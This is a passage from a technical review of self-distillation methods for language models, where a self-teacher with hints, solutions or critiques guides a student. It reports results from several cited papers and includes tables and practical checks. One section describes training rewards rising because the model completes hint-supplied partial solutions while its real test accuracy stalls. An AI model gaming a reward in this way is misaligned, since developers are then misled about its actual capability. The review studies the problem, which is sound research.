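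Two further experiments trained the student on ToolAlpaca for 100 steps, then tested it on both ToolAlpaca and the science questions, which it had not practised. Raising β from 1 to 10 increased the ToolAlpaca score from 51.1% to 57.7%. But the science scores stayed below those of the untrained student at every value of β, so anchoring the target to the student's own probabilities did not prevent training on one task from harming another. Moeini and colleagues report no comparable science scores for SDPO, so the harm may still be smaller than with plain matching.

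The other experiment varied the share of teacher answers in a pool of 128. ToolAlpaca scores differed by only 2.7 points across the range, and a single teacher answer was enough to raise the score 5.7 points above the untrained student's. The best mixture had 32 teacher answers and kept every science score within 2.1 points of the untrained student's. Larger shares lowered all four science scores without improving the ToolAlpaca score. Training on the teacher's answers therefore seems to cause more unwanted changes than training on the student's own re-scored answers, and the half-and-half mixture in the main experiments was probably not the best choice.

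No experiment on a real benchmark replaces S with the log-ratio while keeping everything else the same. W2S-OPD uses a different score, anchor and divergence from the full method and has no teacher answers, so the table cannot show which change produced the gains.

### When a better teacher lowers the reward

All these methods assume that moving toward a teacher with a higher success rate improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can fail when the loss is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, the basic SDPO loss. Their counterexample has three possible answers. The last two columns show how fast each answer's probability changes at the start of training, under an idealised gradient step.

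| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.51 | +0.15 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275. Reverse KL changes each answer's probability in proportion to the student's probability for it times the gap between its log-ratio and the average. The mediocre answer has by far the largest log-ratio, log(0.45/0.05) = 2.2, so the update mainly suppresses it. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, because the student already favours it and rarely gives the excellent one. The student's average reward therefore falls at a rate of 0.19.

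Forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the KL divergence from teacher to student, moves the student straight toward the teacher. Each probability changes in proportion to the difference between the teacher and student columns, and the reward rises at a rate of 0.05, which equals the teacher's advantage.

The failure in this example is temporary. If training with reverse KL continued in these idealised steps, the reward would fall to about 0.23 and then climb to the teacher's 0.325. The failure still matters in practice because developers stop training long before the student matches the teacher, and because a self-teacher that shares the student's weights may get worse during training.

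The score S has the same weakness because it measures how strongly the feedback supports a token, and only the reward measures whether that support is deserved. If the teacher's probabilities without feedback equal the student's, the three scores are 0.26, −0.89 and 0.30. With β = 1, the target gives the answers probabilities of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.73, for an average reward of 0.17. The bad answer scores slightly higher than the excellent one because feedback raised its probability by a larger share of the maximum possible increase.

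The guarantee for forward cross-entropy holds only for small steps on a fixed set of beginnings, and only if the student can move in the teacher's direction. The student can't do this when the prompt does not determine the feedback, as in the example of tied customers.

#### Blame for earlier tokens

Agrawal and colleagues based their method, DistIL, on the imitation method DAgger. In DAgger, the learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. DistIL uses forward cross-entropy and adds a term that SDPO leaves out. When the student and the self-teacher disagree late in an answer, this term lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that led there.

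They prove that leaving out the term can hurt. In their two-step example, the teacher and the student both choose a, b or c first with equal probability, but they disagree about what to do after a. Adding the term makes the student less likely to choose a and raises its chance of choosing b from 1/3 to 2/5. This is an improvement because the example rewards b. If it rewarded a instead, the same update would lower the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5. The term steers the student away from actions that lead to disagreement with the teacher, which helps only when that disagreement signals a mistake.

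DistIL usually did better than SDPO in the experiments. With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% over four science subjects, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%.

Another test used 738 mathematics training problems so hard that GRPO found no correct answers and left the model unchanged. The self-teacher had the reference solutions in its prompt. On AIME25, Qwen3-4B scored 50.3% before training, 49.6% with SDPO, 51.5% with a forward-KL method that lacks the extra term, and 55.3% with DistIL. Qwen3-8B scored 66.9%, 68.3%, 69.7% and 71.1%, in the same order. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, SDPO and the forward-KL method scored within 0.4 points of each other with Qwen3-8B, so the direction of the divergence, the subject of the counterexample, seems to have mattered little there.

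## When the two distributions are far apart

Feedback that reveals more usually leads to better answers, but the model is also less likely to write those answers without it. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint, and three different hints raise this rate. If every correct answer the model can write without a hint remains possible with it, the average exact importance ratio of a correct answer is the success rate without the hint divided by the success rate with it.

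| Hint | Success rate with the hint | Average ratio of a correct answer | Total weight of correct answers in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the topic | 5% | 0.20 | 1 |
| Names the method | 40% | 0.025 | 1 |
| Gives the full solution | 99% | 0.010 | 1 |

With exact ratios, showing the model the full solution adds no more weight to correct answers than showing it the vaguest hint. Dropping the ratios gives all 99 correct answers full weight in training, but the model may be unable to reproduce them without the hint. Loosened ratios fall between these extremes. Guide, which used only approximate ratios, performed well below ordinary GRPO when every problem came with a hint.

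### Missing skill, missing information and memorised answers

A very low ratio does not explain why the unassisted model would not have written an answer. In the earlier example of a proof that the model finds once in a million attempts, the problem may contain everything the model needs. Exact re-weighting is too slow in that case, but imitation may be faster if the model can learn each step.

Now suppose a hidden test accepts only programs that print a particular six-digit code, and the error message contains the code. The unassisted model again has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the ratio is just as low. But the request contains no information about the code, and no weighting or loss function can supply it. If the code differs from user to user, the student can only learn the self-teacher's average behaviour over all the codes.

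A high ratio can also be misleading. After enough training on the same problems, the model may memorise their proofs and write them without any hint. The ratio on those problems is then close to 1, but the model may be no better at new ones.

### Rising rewards and flat test scores

Training rewards can hide this last failure. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) describes training with hints that contained part of the solution. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy on MATH-500 stalled. One likely reason is that the reward includes answers written with the hint, so the model can earn it by completing the partial solution it was given.

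The paper's own method, HINT, instead gives the model a strategic hint when all eight of its answers to a problem are wrong. The model tries again with this hint, which is one sentence that points to the key idea without revealing any part of the answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote these hints in advance from each problem and its final answer. The update then trains the model to give the new answers from the original prompt.

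HINT also computes a score, called affinity, for how well each group of answers fits the model's own distribution. Let ℓ be the logarithm of a token's importance ratio and A the token's advantage. A token is "effective" if |ℓ| is no larger than a limit δ, which roughly means that clipping would not affect it.

EUR = (sum of |A| over effective tokens) / (sum of |A| over all tokens)

UC = standard deviation of ℓ over effective tokens, weighted by |A|

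affinity = EUR × exp( −UC/τ ), with τ = δ/2

EUR, the effective update ratio, is the share of the training signal that remains after clipping. UC stands for "update consistency", although a higher value means the ratios vary more. Affinity is 1 when every ratio is 1.

In the Shortest Path example, the four tokens have log-ratios of −2.89, −0.17, −0.05 and −0.05. With δ = 0.2 and equal advantages, three of them are effective, so EUR is 0.75. UC is 0.056, and the affinity is 0.75 × exp(−0.56), or 0.43.

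HINT multiplies the training objective for a whole group by the group's affinity raised to a power λ of at least 1. A group with an affinity of 0.43 keeps 43% of its weight when λ = 1 and 18% when λ = 2. This limits the influence of groups with a large shift. However, every answer in a group gets the same factor, so the weighting cannot favour sound answers over those that copy the hint. In the example, the token "right", which the model most needs to learn, also lowers the affinity. The paper does not specify whether the ratio's denominator includes the hint. If it does not, every ratio is 1 before the first update, and affinity measures only how far the weights have moved since sampling.

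The table shows average scores without hints on four mathematics benchmarks and three tests of other subjects. LUFFY and BREAD train on full or partial expert solutions.

| Model and tests | GRPO | LUFFY | BREAD | GRPO with strategic hints | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 39.9 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 55.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
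| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 29.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other subjects | 42.2 | 39.9 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other subjects | 43.1 | 41.9 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

In mathematics, strategic hints add 1.5 to 3.2 points to GRPO, and affinity weighting adds another 0.7 to 1.6. The choice of hint therefore seems to matter more than the weighting, although the table has no error margins.

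The paper's worked example doesn't clearly show what the hint contributes. The problem is to find a + b, given that exactly 2,009 positive integers, including 1776, cannot be written as ma + nb. In its first attempt, the model uses the correct formula for the number of such integers but chooses a = 42 and b = 99, which share a factor of 3. The hint is a question about how many integers cannot be written in this form, which the model had already worked out. In its second attempt, the model checks for common factors and finds the answer, 133. It might have done the same without the hint.

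### How much the hint adds

A student that answers directly can learn from a self-teacher in thinking mode even when the teacher gets no hint, so the student's total improvement may overstate how much the hint helped.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with 5,319 mathematics problems. They wrote six kinds of reference for each problem, all ending in the same answer. The shortest was the bare answer, at 13 tokens on average, and the longest was a full reasoning trace of 4,916 tokens. The table shows how much a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved over the untrained model after 100 updates, with thinking allowed at test time.

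| Reference in the self-teacher's prompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Answer only | 2.41 |
| Central method | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 2.38 |

More text did not consistently lead to larger gains. The polished solution's advantage over no reference was 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the six references tested.

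The result also depended on how the student answered. With SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full trace scored 2.0 points above no reference after 50 updates when the student could think, but 10.6 points below no reference when it answered directly. In both model families, training on long thinking-mode answers instead of short direct ones turned gains into losses with the same references.

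### From a better teacher to a better student

A self-teacher's advantage helps the student only if several steps succeed. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), Haoyi Qiu and Akshat Agarwal tested four of them: whether the teacher can use a worked solution, whether the solution improves the teacher's token probabilities, whether the student learns from those probabilities, and whether the student applies what it learned when the solution is absent.

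The table covers three sizes of Qwen3. The hard problems are those each model had failed in twelve earlier attempts. The bottom row compares students after 100 updates in which a thinking-mode teacher supervised their direct answers.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher on hard problems, no solution | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Teacher on hard problems, solution to another problem | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
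| Teacher on hard problems, correct solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Effect of the teacher's solution on the student's test accuracy (points) | −1.4 | −15.2 | −8.6 |

Having the solution made the teacher far better at hard problems, but students whose teachers had solutions ended up doing worse than students whose teachers didn't. The difference at 1.7 billion parameters is within the margin of error. Early in training, after 20 updates, the students whose teachers had solutions were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

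The other tests suggest why the advantage was lost. Only 46% of the teacher's newly correct answers to hard problems were self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the solution. The solution also helped the teacher finish attempts that already contained a mistake, raising its success rate by 22.5 to 26 points. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether a flawed beginning was correct so far, it identified the flaw in only 13% to 25.5% of cases. A teacher can recover by solving the problem again from the solution, without finding the student's mistake. The teacher's token probabilities were little better at identifying mistakes, since the gap between teacher and student was about as large on correct answers as on wrong ones in most settings.

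Answers of near-zero probability remained hard to teach. For each model, Qiu and Agarwal selected 11 to 60 problems that it had failed in all 16 direct attempts, and trained it on them about 16 times over. The trained models' direct answers were correct only 3% to 7% of the time, but the models solved 62% to 78% of the problems when allowed to think. However, the sets were so small that this training took only about 6 to 30 updates.

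A small pilot on verified corrections tested whether students apply what they learn. Students became better at predicting the corrections but did not reliably recover from errors more often. Training only on corrections also lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 7.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.4 points at 8 billion. The pilot had only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them before training, so there was little room to improve.

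The audit also includes evidence that solutions can help. When both teacher and student use thinking mode, they initially differ only in that the teacher sees the solution. In this setting, ordinary self-distillation left the three models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting scores after 100 updates. A variant called Purified OPSD discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the training target closer to the original model. It left the models 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores. OLMo-3-7B, a model from a different family, scored 55.8% before training, 52.4% after training with the ordinary target, and 58.5% with the purified one. The solution therefore contained something the student could learn, but the harm from the ordinary target outweighed that benefit.

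### Students that cite a missing solution

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between teacher and student in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems within eight tries. It solved 95.9% with a full solution in its prompt, and 99.4% with only a plan of the solution. Students of either teacher scored 56% on AIME 2025, down from 66% before training. Some of the students' test answers referred to "the given solution", although the prompt contained only the question.

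Accuracy fell by only about three questions out of 30, and in the paper's main comparison self-distillation left the AIME 2025 score unchanged. The references to a missing solution are better evidence of harm than the scores.

To see what the teacher was steering the student toward, Du and colleagues let the teacher continue from positions where the two log-probabilities differed by at least 2. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations explicitly mentioned the hidden material, while 64 showed signs of correcting a mistake. They also reviewed 15,043 continuations from training and measured how improbable each one was under the student without the hidden material. Among those with an average surprisal of at least 4 nats per token, meaning a typical token probability below 2%, 91% showed leakage.

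In this experiment, a very low probability without the hint usually did mark dependence on hidden text, which supports filtering by probability. Their method gives each of these positions the weight

(L/β) × exp( 1 − L/β )

where L is the average surprise of the continuation. The weight peaks at 1 when L = β and falls on both sides, so the method trains most on advice that is new to the student but still plausible. They set β to 1 for tokens the teacher favours and 2.5 for tokens it opposes. At L = 4, the weights are 0.20 and 0.88, so the filter removes little of the suspect advice about tokens the teacher opposes.

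### Larger models

A hint may also add less as a model improves. Hossain and colleagues found that self-distillation on reference solutions raised average accuracy on three competition benchmarks by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 points at 4 billion and 0.14 points at 8 billion. They link this decline to the shrinking advantage the solution gives the teacher.

But the gain also depends on the training budget. In another of the paper's comparisons, with larger batches and up to 200 updates instead of 100, self-distillation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 2.16 points, to 64.80%. Models of that size are therefore not limited to the near-zero gain.

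Hossain and colleagues also found that the teacher's advantage was concentrated on failed answers. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from a point in an answer that had ended correctly, it succeeded 95% of the time on its own and 99% with the solution. Yet about 70% of ordinary training used answers that never reached a correct result.

OASIS samples eight answers to each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. The self-teacher sees another of the model's own attempts instead of a reference solution. OASIS improved on the untrained models by 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points, from the smallest model to the largest, though most of these results come from single training runs. It keeps the two distributions close, but it cannot learn from problems where all eight answers are wrong. It also generated 43.5 million tokens while training the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared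 with 2.76 million for ordinary self-distillation.

#### A cap that removes the correction

The usual loss in these experiments has a safeguard against large gaps between the two distributions, but it can slow learning. Developers cap each token's term in the forward KL divergence, q log(q/p), at 0.05, where q is the self-teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. Hossain and colleagues prove that when a token's term is capped, the loss no longer directly pushes up the student's probability for that token.

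In the three-token version of the Shortest Path example, the student gives "right" a probability of 0.05, "infeasible" 0.9 and a third token 0.05, while the self-teacher gives them 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. The term for "right" is 0.9 × log 18, or 2.6, far above the cap. With the cap, a small gradient step on the logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) raises the probability of "right" by about 1/29 as much as it would without the cap. The third token, which is not part of the correct answer, gains more than twice as much probability as "right".

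Zhang and colleagues used the same cap, as did Qiu and Agarwal in their main runs, so these studies may underestimate how much a model can learn from a solution. However, Qiu and Agarwal saw accuracy decline late in training even in a run without the cap.

### Hints that reveal less

The developer can also change what the feedback contains to reduce the shift before choosing any weights. HINT's strategic sentences are one example. Du and colleagues instead divide a solution into steps and record which steps depend on which. The teacher sees the steps the student's answer has already reached and those it could take next. Combined with ordering problems from easy to hard, this method raised the share of questions solved within eight tries from 62.2% to 68.9% on three benchmarks, or six more questions out of 90.

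Revealing only the final answer is not necessarily safer, even though it is short. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a weaker student model learned from a stronger teacher that was given different kinds of help. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 71.3% when the teacher's hints gave the steps without carrying them out, 63.0% when the teacher had no hints, and 59.5% when it saw only the final answer.

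### Critiques that follow the student's steps

A reference solution often differs from the student's answer in method, notation and wording, even where the student is right. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tried to remove these irrelevant differences. Their critic, QwQ-32B, reads the student's answer alongside the reference solution and writes a critique that copies the correct steps almost word for word, replaces the first wrong step and continues in the student's style. As in SDPO, a self-teacher with this critique in its prompt re-scores the original answer.

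Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a blog post about the study, illustrates the goal with a short program that has "=" where it needs "==". When the feedback points out this error, token probabilities change most around the error and barely change for most other tokens.

Copying matters because language models tend to repeat text from their prompts. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without copying it, the self-teacher lowered the probability of many correct tokens. When the critic copied the wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher made the error more likely. The critique therefore had to include the correct steps and leave out the wrong one.

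Kara and Ersoy trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 answers to each.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority vote correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Self-distillation, step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

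Step-aligned critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 points in average accuracy. Self-distillation with the reference solution accounts for 10.84 of these points, and aligning the feedback adds the other 5.27. The self-teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, which may explain part of the 10.84 points. This difference cannot explain the 5.27, because it was present in both self-distillation runs.

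The size of the advantage is uncertain. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on that measure on the same 30 test problems, which tends to inflate the scores. At the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by about 8 points. The critic was also much larger than the student and had the reference solution, so its corrections could pass on part of that solution. Kara and Ersoy chose problems that the student sometimes solved, partly because the critic would otherwise have to write a complete solution, which would make the two kinds of feedback the same.

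### A teacher that keeps the answer to itself

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, narrow the gap by restricting what the teacher may say. In their method, LEAP, a student acts in an environment and a teacher with information the student lacks corrects its reasoning and actions. The teacher is told to use this information without revealing it. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the student may be searching drawers for a phone that the teacher knows is on a desk. The teacher advises it to check the desks first because phones are often there, a rule the student can apply in other houses.

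Choudhury and Sodhi prove a guarantee for the best student from repeated rounds of training:

student's reward per step ≥ teacher's reward per step − H(ε + γ)

ε measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the best policy without the hidden information, H reflects how hard mistakes are to undo, and γ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds. Suppose H is 1 and γ is negligible. If a teacher has a reward of 0.9 and an ε of 0.5, the bound guarantees its student a reward of only 0.4, while a teacher with a reward of 0.8 and an ε of 0.1 gives a guarantee of 0.7. The bound does not prove that the better-informed teacher will fail, since its student may do better than the guarantee.

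The experiments did show a large failure when the teacher was least restricted in using hidden information. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts that let the teacher use increasing amounts of it, and ran one round of training with each. The student's success rate on new games started at 65.7%. It rose to 73.1% with the most restricted teacher and 91% with the middle one, but fell to 5.2% with the least restricted one. That teacher's corrections stated where objects were, so a student trained on them learns to act on locations it has no way of knowing.

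After further rounds with GPT-4o as the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student reached 91.8%, while GPT-4o without the hidden information solved 65.7%. The student also reached 91.8% when the same small model was the teacher, so the hidden information mattered more than the teacher's size. ALFWorld suits this method because objects tend to be in typical places. If their locations were random, the teacher could at best teach an efficient search order. In a test of Bash commands, where GPT-4o was already strong, a 70-billion-parameter student only matched it (71.8% against 71.3%).

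### The price of narrowing the gap

These methods spend more on preparing the feedback so that less of it goes to waste.

| Approach | Extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic hints (HINT) | A large model writes one reusable hint per problem, and the student makes another set of attempts after failures | A vague hint may still not lead to a correct answer |
| Partial solutions (Du and colleagues) | Models turn each solution into a graph of steps and check the student's progress on every answer | The graph covers only one route to the solution |
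| Step-aligned critiques (Kara and Ersoy) | A capable critic writes a new critique of every answer | The critique becomes a full solution when the student is lost |
| Constrained teacher (Choudhury and Sodhi) | The student repeatedly acts in the environment, and the teacher writes long corrections | The teacher may reveal the hidden information despite its instructions |

Strategic hints probably require the fewest resources for a large set of problems that the developer will use repeatedly. Step-aligned critiques make more sense when the student's answers are mostly right and fail at an identifiable step. None of these approaches can supply a fact that the user's prompt doesn't specify.

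### Checks before and after training

A developer can begin by sampling unassisted answers to the training problems. If 64 attempts at a problem all fail, the success rate is probably below 5%, and exact re-weighting will teach the model little from that problem. The developer can then score the improved answers under both prompts and record each token's probability ratio as well as the product of the ratios. The tokens with the lowest ratios are worth reading by hand, because they may mark a new choice of method or a copied fact. Testing a stronger model on the original prompt alone can help distinguish a missing skill from missing information.

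The developer should also estimate the effective sample size, although it can be high even when the batch has missed the most important answers. Exact whole-answer weights should average about 1 over many samples, so their mean is a useful second check. For the earlier group with four copies of A and four of B, the mean is only 0.06, which suggests that the group contains none of the answers the unassisted model usually writes. A single group can have a low mean by chance, but a low mean over many groups suggests that the samples are missing important answers.

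To find out whether the feedback itself helped, the developer needs one training run without feedback and another with length-matched feedback on a different problem. All the runs should use the same thinking modes and number of updates. Both controls are necessary because irrelevant text can lower performance. In Qiu and Agarwal's test of recovery from errors, a solution to another problem lowered the teacher's success rate by 7 to 15 points compared with no solution. Comparing the correct solution only with an irrelevant one would therefore have overstated how much the correct solution helped.

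The developer can count how often phrases such as "the given solution" or "the feedback" appear in unassisted answers before and after training. This count will miss cases like the alphabetical sorting of tied customers, so a reviewer who sees only the original prompt should also check a sample of answers for invented facts and unexplained choices.

Accuracy tests should include new problems of the same kind, other subjects and every mode in which users will run the model. They should also be repeated, because Robert and Qader note that one question changes an AIME score by more than three points and that two sets of random samples from the same model can differ by as much as fifteen. The developer should also count how many problems the model solves at least once in several attempts. In one study Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-answer accuracy from 71.9%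 to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Such a model is slightly better for users who ask once but worse for those who can sample many answers and check them.
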